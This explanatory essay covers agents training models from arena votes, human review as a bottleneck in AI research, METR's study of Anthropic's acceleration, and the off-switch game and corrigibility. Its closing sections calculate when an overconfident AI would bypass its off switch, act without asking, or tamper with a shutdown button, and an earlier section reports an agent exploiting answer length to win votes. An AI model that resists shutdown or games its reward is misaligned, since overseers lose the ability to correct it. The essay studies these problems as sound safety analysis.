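Ten frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, worked as agents. Each started from the same pretrained NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. The first stage lasted six days, though two agents joined about two days late. Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour) and $300 of credit to pay for its own thinking. The instructions were to produce the strongest possible model, with a warning that hidden tests and people would judge it. They did not specify a benchmark or mention safety.

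No person chose the training data or wrote the code, but people ran the computing cluster and stepped in once to limit how much memory each job could reserve. All ten agents trained their models to imitate public collections of example answers, and six added preference tuning on public data. The agents therefore relied on earlier human work even before anyone had judged their models.

NVIDIA had also turned the same base model into an assistant, NVIDIA Instruct, which served as the yardstick. For each benchmark,

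progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base score)

On one test of following instructions, the base model scored 15.0, NVIDIA Instruct scored 33.3, and the model that GPT-6 Astra trained scored 27.7, closing 69% of the gap between the other two. Across 12 benchmarks, the Astra-trained model closed a median of 76% of the gap, while the other nine models closed between 32% and 57%. NVIDIA Instruct answered with its reasoning mode off, so the scores used for comparison were lower than they could have been.

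The agents' own tests could be a poor measure of progress. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its model answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had put together, but that model had closed only 41% of the gap.

People then judged the models at a conference in San Francisco and online. A visitor typed a question, read two anonymous answers side by side, and voted for one, a tie, or "both are bad". After Huang and colleagues removed careless votes, 1,291 remained.

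### Three more days with the votes

In the second stage, each agent continued from its own model with three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150. It also received the 213 to 276 comparisons that included its model, each with the question, both answers and the vote. Visitors then compared the new models in a second arena. NVIDIA Instruct was the only model in both arenas, so Huang and colleagues measured each model's distance from it in each arena.

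The ratings are Bradley–Terry scores, scaled so that a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes. Eight of the ten models came closer to NVIDIA Instruct, and the median gain over all ten was 28 points. A gain of that size would take a model from an even split with an opponent to winning about 54% of votes.

| Agent | Median answer, tokens | Rating relative to NVIDIA Instruct | Gain | Use of the comparisons |
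|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | 172 | Imitated preferred answers |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | 98 | Imitated preferred answers |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | 68 | Did not train on them |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | 60 | Imitated preferred answers |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | 45 | Preference tuning |
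| Grok 4.7 | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | 10 | Preference tuning |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | 9 | Imitated preferred answers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | 6 | Wrote corrected answers |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | −13 | Preference tuning |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | −14 | Preference tuning |

No model gained anything close to 28 points. Five gained 45 or more, and the other five hardly moved.

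The median change in benchmark scores was only two percentage points of the gap, though six of the ten models improved. Models that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two changes was −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could be due to chance with only ten models. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters, but its benchmark progress fell from 57% to 39%, largely because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs read.

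### Adjusting for style

These ratings allow for voters' liking for long, heavily formatted answers. Huang and colleagues added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length, headings, list items and bold text. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates how much each feature sways voters, along with the models' ratings. The measure for length is

(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

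which is 0.5 for answers of 300 and 100 tokens. In the second arena, an answer one standard deviation ahead on this measure would win about 60% of votes against an equally rated model with the same formatting. The adjusted rating estimates how a model would do if its answers and its opponent's had the same style.

With the adjustment for style, the Astra-trained model and NVIDIA Instruct were level in both arenas. Without it, NVIDIA Instruct led the first arena by 1,182 to 1,161. In the second, it scored 1,134, against 1,053 for the DeepSeek-trained model and 1,041 for the Astra-trained one. In an extra round of direct comparisons, it won 39 of its 65 contests with the Astra-trained model and lost 18. Voters preferred NVIDIA's answers as written, but differences in style were enough to account for its lead.

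Which rating is fairer depends on why people chose the longer answers, which the votes don't show because they record only which answer won. The adjustment removes an error if people mistook length for quality, but it also removes some real quality if the longer answers covered more of what they had asked.

### What the agents learned from the votes

In the first arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Nobody told the agents this, but one worked out that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its training answers and its model's standing instructions to encourage longer replies. Another used a reward model to choose training prompts and model versions. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone. Training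 hard against such a reward model risks overoptimisation.

The DeepSeek-trained model changed most. A fifth of its early answers were shorter than 150 characters, and people had rated it last. The agent trained it on the winning answers from its comparisons, repeating each 60 times, and its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Some of the added length was probably useful, since a reply of a sentence or two often leaves out something the person needed.

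But longer answers cannot explain every gain. The Step-trained model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length, and the Astra-trained model kept its rank with much shorter ones. The agents also used the comparisons to find incomplete answers, needless refusals, repetition and replies that broke off early. GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 corrected answers based on its comparisons and set aside 43 comparisons for testing.

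Training could make a model safer or less safe. On a test that scores how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, the MiniMax-trained model went from 2.6 to 24.5. The votes do not explain this rise, because the MiniMax agent trained on its model's own answers to public prompts and to school and competition maths problems, not on its comparisons. Three other models became noticeably less helpful with harmful requests, including the DeepSeek-trained one, which fell from 12.2 to 1.2. Votes on everyday questions contain little information about how a model handles dangerous ones, so a higher rating is no evidence that a model is safer.

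### Whether the votes caused the gains

Every agent received both the votes and three more days. No group had the extra time without the votes, so some or all of the improvement might have come from further training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons "do not isolate the effect of human feedback".

The MiniMax-trained model made the third-largest gain without training on its comparisons, which makes further training a serious alternative explanation for the gains. This was an accidental and imperfect control because the agent could still have read the comparisons and learned what people liked.

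Chance may also explain some of the gains. The three lowest-rated models in the first arena made three of the four largest gains, and a model that does badly partly because of unlucky pairings or voters will tend to do better next time even if it doesn't change. Weak models also have more obvious faults to fix, which could produce the same pattern. Each agent ran only once, which makes chance harder to rule out.

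All ten gains are also measured against the same model, NVIDIA Instruct. It joined the first arena on the third day, and the 95% interval for its rating there ran from 990 to 1,200. Its rating fell from 1,094 to 1,054 between the arenas. Because ratings in each arena average 1,000, that fall alone determines the ten models' average gain of 44 points. The combined uncertainty from both arenas is roughly 130 points either way, so the results are compatible with no average improvement. Eight models narrowing the gap is therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be.

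The evidence for the DeepSeek-trained model's rise is stronger. Its intervals were 815 to 952 in the first arena and 974 to 1,065 in the second, so it almost certainly improved relative to the other models. The cause is uncertain, because the comparisons gave its agent both people's votes and other models' answers, which it could copy.

A better experiment would make several copies of each first-stage model and randomly assign them to groups with the same time and computing budget:

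| Group | What the agent receives | What the group would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new | The effect of more training |
| 2 | Questions and answers without votes | The value of seeing real questions and rivals' answers |
| 3 | The same, with votes from an AI judge | Whether AI feedback is enough |
| 4 | The same, with people's votes | The added value of human feedback |

People would then compare models from the different groups, along with the originals, directly in a single arena. The difference between the second and fourth groups would measure the effect of the votes. For one pair of groups, an 80% chance of detecting a 54% win rate at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,200 decisive votes, and the entire second arena collected 1,002. Each agent would also need several runs, because even with more votes, one lucky training run could explain the difference.

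### Experiments with a comparison group

Some other studies of users' reactions do have a comparison group. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, drew on users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users praised the answer in only about 1% of their messages, but in about 27% they tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its answer using this feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite.

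With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. A comparison model that trained on new answers written without the user's message reached 46.3%. Training without the users' feedback therefore produced about 14 of the 19.5 percentage points gained, and the feedback added at most six. The comparison model also did not see the original answer, which may explain part of the difference. In a small study, ten people preferred the feedback-trained model's answers to the starting model's 72.6% of the time, but they did not judge the comparison model.

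The raw messages were also of limited use. When Jin and colleagues trained on the rewrites without first filtering out poor ones, most of the gain disappeared. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from the same kind of message without rewriting the whole answer. It gives each token a score of

log P(token | request, user's reply) − log P(token | request)

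where both probabilities also take account of the answer so far. Suppose someone asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint makes the extra words less likely in hindsight, so their scores are negative, and training discourages them.

*RSI Arena* differs from these studies in using votes between rival answers. The closest controlled test of such data is in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which describes three training runs that differed only in how much of their data came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o compared each resulting model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the same site. The model trained without arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one trained with 30% arena data won 42.7%, and the one trained with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. The arena data caused the gain, although its questions and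 answers may have mattered more than the votes.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Meta's chatbot and randomly assigned real users to them. The versions differed only in how much weight the reward gave to an answer's likelihood of receiving a heart emoji. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight and by 28% with a larger one. Hearts were rare, so the larger rise was from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 answers.

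This is strong evidence that training on users' reactions changes how users react, but poor evidence that the chatbot became more useful. Its helpfulness scores from a separate reward model fell by 4% and 16%. Answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful. The model also learned to say goodbye, since people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight.

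Meta has also repeated the cycle many times. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement over a baseline, and one of the seven raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. The main reward came from trained annotators because users' signals were too noisy. The tests show that improvement can continue over many rounds with people involved, at least if engagement counts as improvement, but not what the team would have achieved without the feedback.

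Repeated learning goes wrong when users cannot see whether the system succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which of a day's attempts small models should train on each night, using simulated users. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. In an online shopping task where users knew whether they had got the right product, another method chose attempts by having a separate model read users' reactions and ignore vague or merely polite ones. Four of the five models trained this way stayed close to models trained on true outcomes for two weeks, but by day 60 the method did no better than self-judging.

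In a customer service task, the customer saw only the conversation, not whether the agent had completed the request. 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Visitors to *RSI Arena* must sometimes have faced a similar problem. About a quarter of the questions that Huang and colleagues could classify asked for facts or mathematics, and a visitor who didn't know the answer could only judge how convincing each reply looked.

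## How much human work slows AI research

The agents in *RSI Arena* trained their models almost unaided, but people chose the project and ran the computing cluster. Staff at AI companies do this kind of work all the time, deciding which experiments get computing power, reviewing new code before it joins the shared codebase, and approving the next training run. Very little of this work is labelling, so cheaper labels would not remove the need for it.

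How much human work slows a project depends on how much of the project's time it takes and how much faster the rest of the project becomes. Whatever the people add is the benefit to weigh against that delay.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Let a project take one unit of time, and let h be the share of that time in which people have to do the work. If AI does the rest s times faster, the project takes h + (1 − h)/s, so the speed-up is

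1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

If h is 10% and s is 8, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/8 = 0.2125 of its former time, so it runs 4.7 times faster. People's work takes as long as before, but it now fills 47% of the shorter project. Even if AI did its part instantly, people's work would still take 10% of the former time, so the project could never run more than ten times faster.

| Share that stays human | Rest runs 2 times faster | 8 times | 100 times | Limit |
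|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 7.0 | 33.6 | 50 |

The more a company has automated, the more it gains by cutting the remaining human work. When the overall speed-up is 4.7, doubling the AI's speed again would raise it to 6.4, and halving the human work would raise it to 5.9. But once the AI runs 100 times faster, doubling its speed raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.6, while halving the human work raises it to 16.8. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as the systems improve, even if the people work as well as ever.

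The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. In practice, a person can review one project while agents work on several others. With enough agents, that person could finish nearly ten times as many projects as before, though each would still take about a fifth as long as it did before.

Time spent waiting for a person also counts as part of the human share. Suppose an agent works on a task for six hours and needs ten minutes of somebody's time halfway through. If the person answers immediately, the task takes 3% longer. If the question arrives at midnight and nobody sees it until nine, the task takes two and a half times as long. Better staffing would eliminate most of that delay while keeping a person involved.

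### More output, more to review

Amdahl's law holds the amount of human work fixed, but AI can increase it. An agent may write longer code than a programmer would for the same job, or produce ten versions of an experiment where a person would have produced one. If a project now generates v times as much to review, the speed-up becomes

1 / [v·h + (1 − h)/s]

With the same h and s, doubling the material for review cuts the speed-up from 4.7 to 3.2, and increasing it eightfold cuts the speed-up to 1.1.

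Queues form before reviewers reach full capacity. If changes arrive at random and review times also vary randomly, a standard result gives the average time from submission to approval as 1/(capacity − arrivals). For a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day, that average is a fifth of a day when five arrive daily, a whole day when nine arrive, and ten days when 9.9 arrive. A team can therefore seem to cope well with AI-written code until a small further increase causes long delays.

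Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models and that human code review has become the bottleneck. According to Fortune, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

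Companies can also have models review code, which lowers v. But then the final check is AI feedback, and a reviewing model may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code.

### From more code to more research

Research output may grow less than the amount of code written. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how much the eightfold increase in code reported by Anthropic raised a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before 2025, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled output under every economic model he tried. He adds that others at METR disagree.

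He starts from the fact that researchers do more than write code. Suppose coding used to take half their time and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much research, and so would use only twice as much code. A commenter on Kwa's note makes the same point. If they use eight times as much, they must be putting more code into each piece of research, for example by running checks they once considered too much trouble.

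Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a formula such as

research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But if half of the new code is padding, useful code has risen only fourfold and output doubles. The estimate therefore depends on code quality, which a line count does not measure.

Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI are hard to interpret. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people who have AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before. A researcher who makes twenty charts in the time one used to take may learn little more from them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence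 about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Experiments don't rely on people's impressions, but they now probably understate how much AI speeds up work, whereas self-reports probably exaggerate it. METR had been paying open-source developers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks without AI. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to work this way, and that 30% to 50% of those it surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trials therefore miss many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Neither trials nor self-reports establish how much faster a whole company moves.

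### How much AI does by itself

Companies also report how much work their models do without a person directing each step. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and they said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly the tedious ones. A year later, the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic had its own models do the rating, so the figure would be too high if Claude overrates its own part.

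OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful agent tasks in its four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to intervene. This figure doesn't include how long the interventions took, and under Amdahl's law an afternoon of debugging would limit the overall speedup much more than a one-line clarification.

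### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine the data behind such figures. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers studied internal surveys, test scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute (the computing power used in training), staff numbers and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

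They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a model can grade, so the estimate covers the kind of work for which the case for doing without human feedback is already strongest.

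The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's models climbed this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. An earlier estimate, in the technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to having data from the newer models.

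METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which ruled out the simplest explanation for the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the old pace is set at 1 and the new pace at 2, one reading of the 80% is that AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without it. On that reading, AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast.

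Staff told METR that most of that gain came from AI assisting them and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. Anthropic's index fits this account. If Claude led 26% of the work and did it instantly, while everything else went at the old speed, the overall speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The rest of the gain would have to come from work that people still led. This is only a rough check, because the index may not measure how long each kind of work used to take.

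One researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions "because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Here, people supply the ideas and decide which results to pursue. AI has shortened the time it takes to find out whether an idea works.

Staff themselves gave much larger figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR gave the polls very little weight, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if individuals really worked 12 times faster but AI made the company only 1.7 times faster, about 56% of the original research time must have gone on things that individual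 speed does not shorten. Some of that would be review and approval, but training runs and experiments also take time, so 56% is far too high an estimate of the delay that people cause.

### Doubts about the doubling

METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and other selections of tests and models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most were near 2.

| What the estimate measures | Speed-up |
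|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 |
| The index without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Benchmarks with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 |
| Staff members' own productivity, by their own account | About 12 |

Ord, a philosopher, objects that Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually produce a one-time jump in ability. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this the strongest criticism she has seen. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year. If the underlying pace increases to 14 and a larger run adds 5 points once, the index rises by 19 that year. Progress then looks 1.9 times as fast, but the extra 5 points may not come again the next year. METR's finding about compute does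 not rule this out, because compute can grow at the same average rate as before but in large steps.

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when rivals' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Catching up could speed up one company for a while without speeding up the whole field.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the comparison using public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the check convinced him. Other people can repeat his check, but Shlegeris's point is harder to assess because almost nobody outside METR and Anthropic has seen the evidence behind it.

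Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full report ran to about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means outsiders are least able to test the 80% estimate, the figure that bears most directly on AI's contribution. METR's researchers had some disagreements of their own, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

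The benchmarks may overstate or understate how much AI progress has sped up. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani list METR's warnings that progress on messy tasks may not have sped up as much, and that the earlier pace may have been faster than it looks. But an index of test scores can evidently also miss improvements, since scores on mathematics tests have hardly accelerated even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

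The public evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research on gradable tasks, but it supports a 1.4x speedup and a 2x speedup equally well. Nothing in it suggests that Anthropic had to remove people from research to go faster, since most of the speedup came while people were directing the work.

### The line Anthropic drew for itself

The exact figure matters because Anthropic had promised to take stronger security and monitoring measures by the time AI was producing two years of progress in one. In August, its public risk report said the acceleration was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

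METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. Before that, Rodriguez reports, the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the implications.

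This kind of gap is a different human delay from slow code review. The research had reached the threshold, or nearly reached it, before the people responsible had agreed on how to measure it and what to do next. A faster decision would have put the promised precautions in place sooner, but it would not have sped up the development of a better model.

### When a person's time pays for itself

A person who chooses better experiments can make research faster, even though each experiment has to wait for them. The arithmetic so far includes only the delay from human work, not this benefit.

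Lin and colleagues estimated that testing one change to a fairly small language model takes about 45 hours on a single chip. If one change in ten is worth keeping, finding a good one takes 450 hours of testing on average. A researcher could spend an hour on each proposed change, rejecting weak ideas and improving others. If that raised the share of good changes among those tested to 15%, each test with its review would take 46 hours, but finding a good change would take only about 307. The extra hour would save time overall even if it raised the success rate only from 10% to 10.3%.

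When a test takes one second, an agent could try thousands of alternatives during the same hour of review, so the review would not be worth the delay. Human judgement is therefore most valuable where trials are slow or expensive, and where no test can measure whether a result was worth having.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. Still, the agents fell short in parts of the work other than engineering, which is where AI saves the most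 time. McCandlish likewise reads METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

Evidence from outside AI research is less favourable to keeping people involved. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

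The result depended on the task and on whether people or the AI were better at it alone. Combinations tended to do worse on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and better on creating things, such as writing text. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When people were better at the task overall, they also seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI.

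Approving AI-written code is a decision, so this is a warning about review. Imagine a reviewer who catches half of an AI's wrong answers and corrects them, but also replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 81.5%

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 92.75%, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil. This reviewer lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 91% of the time.

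Some human review can still be useful above that level. A company could send its reviewers only the changes that are most likely to be wrong, or those where a mistake would do the most harm. Most of the experiments covered in the review predate agents that work for hours, and they compared performance on single tasks, whereas research projects involve many connected choices. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could tell afterwards whether people or AI had done better. A company needs someone able to judge the work to find this out before it decides whether to remove its reviewers.

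Human approval also serves purposes other than improving average accuracy. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 over its agents' behaviour, and a calculation using Amdahl's law would treat that pause only as lost time.

### Whether faster research can keep feeding itself

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a note on definitions, two METR researchers write that some apply it whenever better models help to improve models, which would include what Anthropic is already doing. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Others require the process to be fully autonomous. Lambert has called the present process "lossy self-improvement" because friction removes part of each gain before it reaches the next model.

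The same two researchers and seven other economists avoid the term as a technical one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, and break it down into separate effects. A minimal version of this kind of model needs only two. Let A stand for how capable AI is, and let the growth rate of A be proportional to

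A^(a − b)

where a is how strongly better AI speeds up research and b is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%, and progress keeps accelerating. If a is only 0.2, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%. AI still helps with research in the second case, just not enough to make up for the harder problems.

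The economists consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. They discuss several ways acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, and models improving at research but not much at other things. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimates are rough and preliminary.

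METR's study of Anthropic found no strong sign that algorithms, data or computing power would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view several times as more information came in, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. He takes the findings as grounds for stopping the companies, and says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such an extrapolation assumes that whatever limits research now will keep easing at the same rate.

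Human work is one of those limits. If people must do a fixed 10% of the original work, research can never run more than ten times faster, however capable AI becomes. As AI approaches that limit, further improvements in AI add almost nothing to the speed of research, so a falls towards zero. With b above zero, progress then slows. The human share must therefore keep shrinking for the acceleration to sustain itself.

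Anthropic's index suggests that the human share of AI research has been shrinking, at least in the work that Claude can lead under supervision, and AI companies have begun to automate some safety research as well. The decline could stop if the remaining work is mostly choosing problems and judging results that no test can grade, as the rejected papers suggest it might be. It could also continue because a company stops asking its staff for approvals they can still give. Research would speed up whether AI took over the work or people merely stopped doing it, so it is impossible to tell which happened from speed alone.

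## Why the power to correct a system has value

Human approval prevents mistakes, but this benefit is harder to see than the delay because the mistakes never happen. A simple game makes it possible to calculate the benefit and to identify when a system would, by its own estimate, do better by ignoring the people who could stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot considering a single action. The robot can act before anyone has a chance to stop it, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or defer by proposing the action and waiting for a person to allow it or press the off switch. It tries to do whatever is most valuable to the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

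Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. On average, the robot's choices are worth:

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to a person who knows whether the action is good | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 | 4.6 |

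Without the person, the robot's best choice would be to switch off, which is worth 0. The person's power to decide is therefore worth 6 if they never err and 4.6 if they err one time in ten. With an error rate of e, deferring to the person is worth 6 − 14e, so even a poor judge helps as long as e is below about 43%. But the person's decision has to depend on whether the action is good. Someone who tossed a coin would allow the action half the time, for an average of −1.

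Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad. The person's choice gives the robot information, and information that takes nothing to obtain cannot make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average.

### How confidence removes the reason to defer

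Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is good. Acting is worth 10, while deferring to the person who errs 10% of the time is worth only 9, because they would wrongly stop it one time in ten. The robot would disable the switch if it could. It doesn't even need to be certain. If it gives the action a probability p of being good, then

acting = 30p − 20

deferring = 11p − 2

and acting comes out ahead once p is above 18/19, or about 95%.

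Sometimes this is the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot relies on its own confidence, which may be too high. If one in ten of the actions it is certain about turn out badly, acting is worth 7 on average and deferring is worth 7.9. People would be better off keeping the switch, but the robot would still compare 10 with 9 and bypass it. In this game, a system's willingness to accept correction depends on how often it expects to be wrong, even though the value of correction to people depends on how often it actually is.

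An AI system that is confident about what people want may stop asking them if it has even slight doubts about their answers. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that thinks booking a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user's answer is reliable. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. People misspeak, lie and deceive themselves about what they want, so a realistic assistant could easily expect more errors than that.

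Developers cannot solve this by making a system as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too much uncertainty produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that such a robot would ask for human input so often as to be too inefficient to be useful.

### Corrigibility

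The robot in the game defers only when it expects to gain by it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) sought a more dependable willingness to accept correction and shutdown. They define a corrigible system as one that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and ensures that any system it builds is corrigible too.

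They expected most capable systems to lack this disposition by default. A system usually achieves less of its goal if someone turns it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even without a survival instinct.

One remedy is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button, but it is hard to set the right reward. Suppose a system's expected reward for continuing is 100, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The system can tamper with the button to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change reduces its expected reward for continuing to 95.

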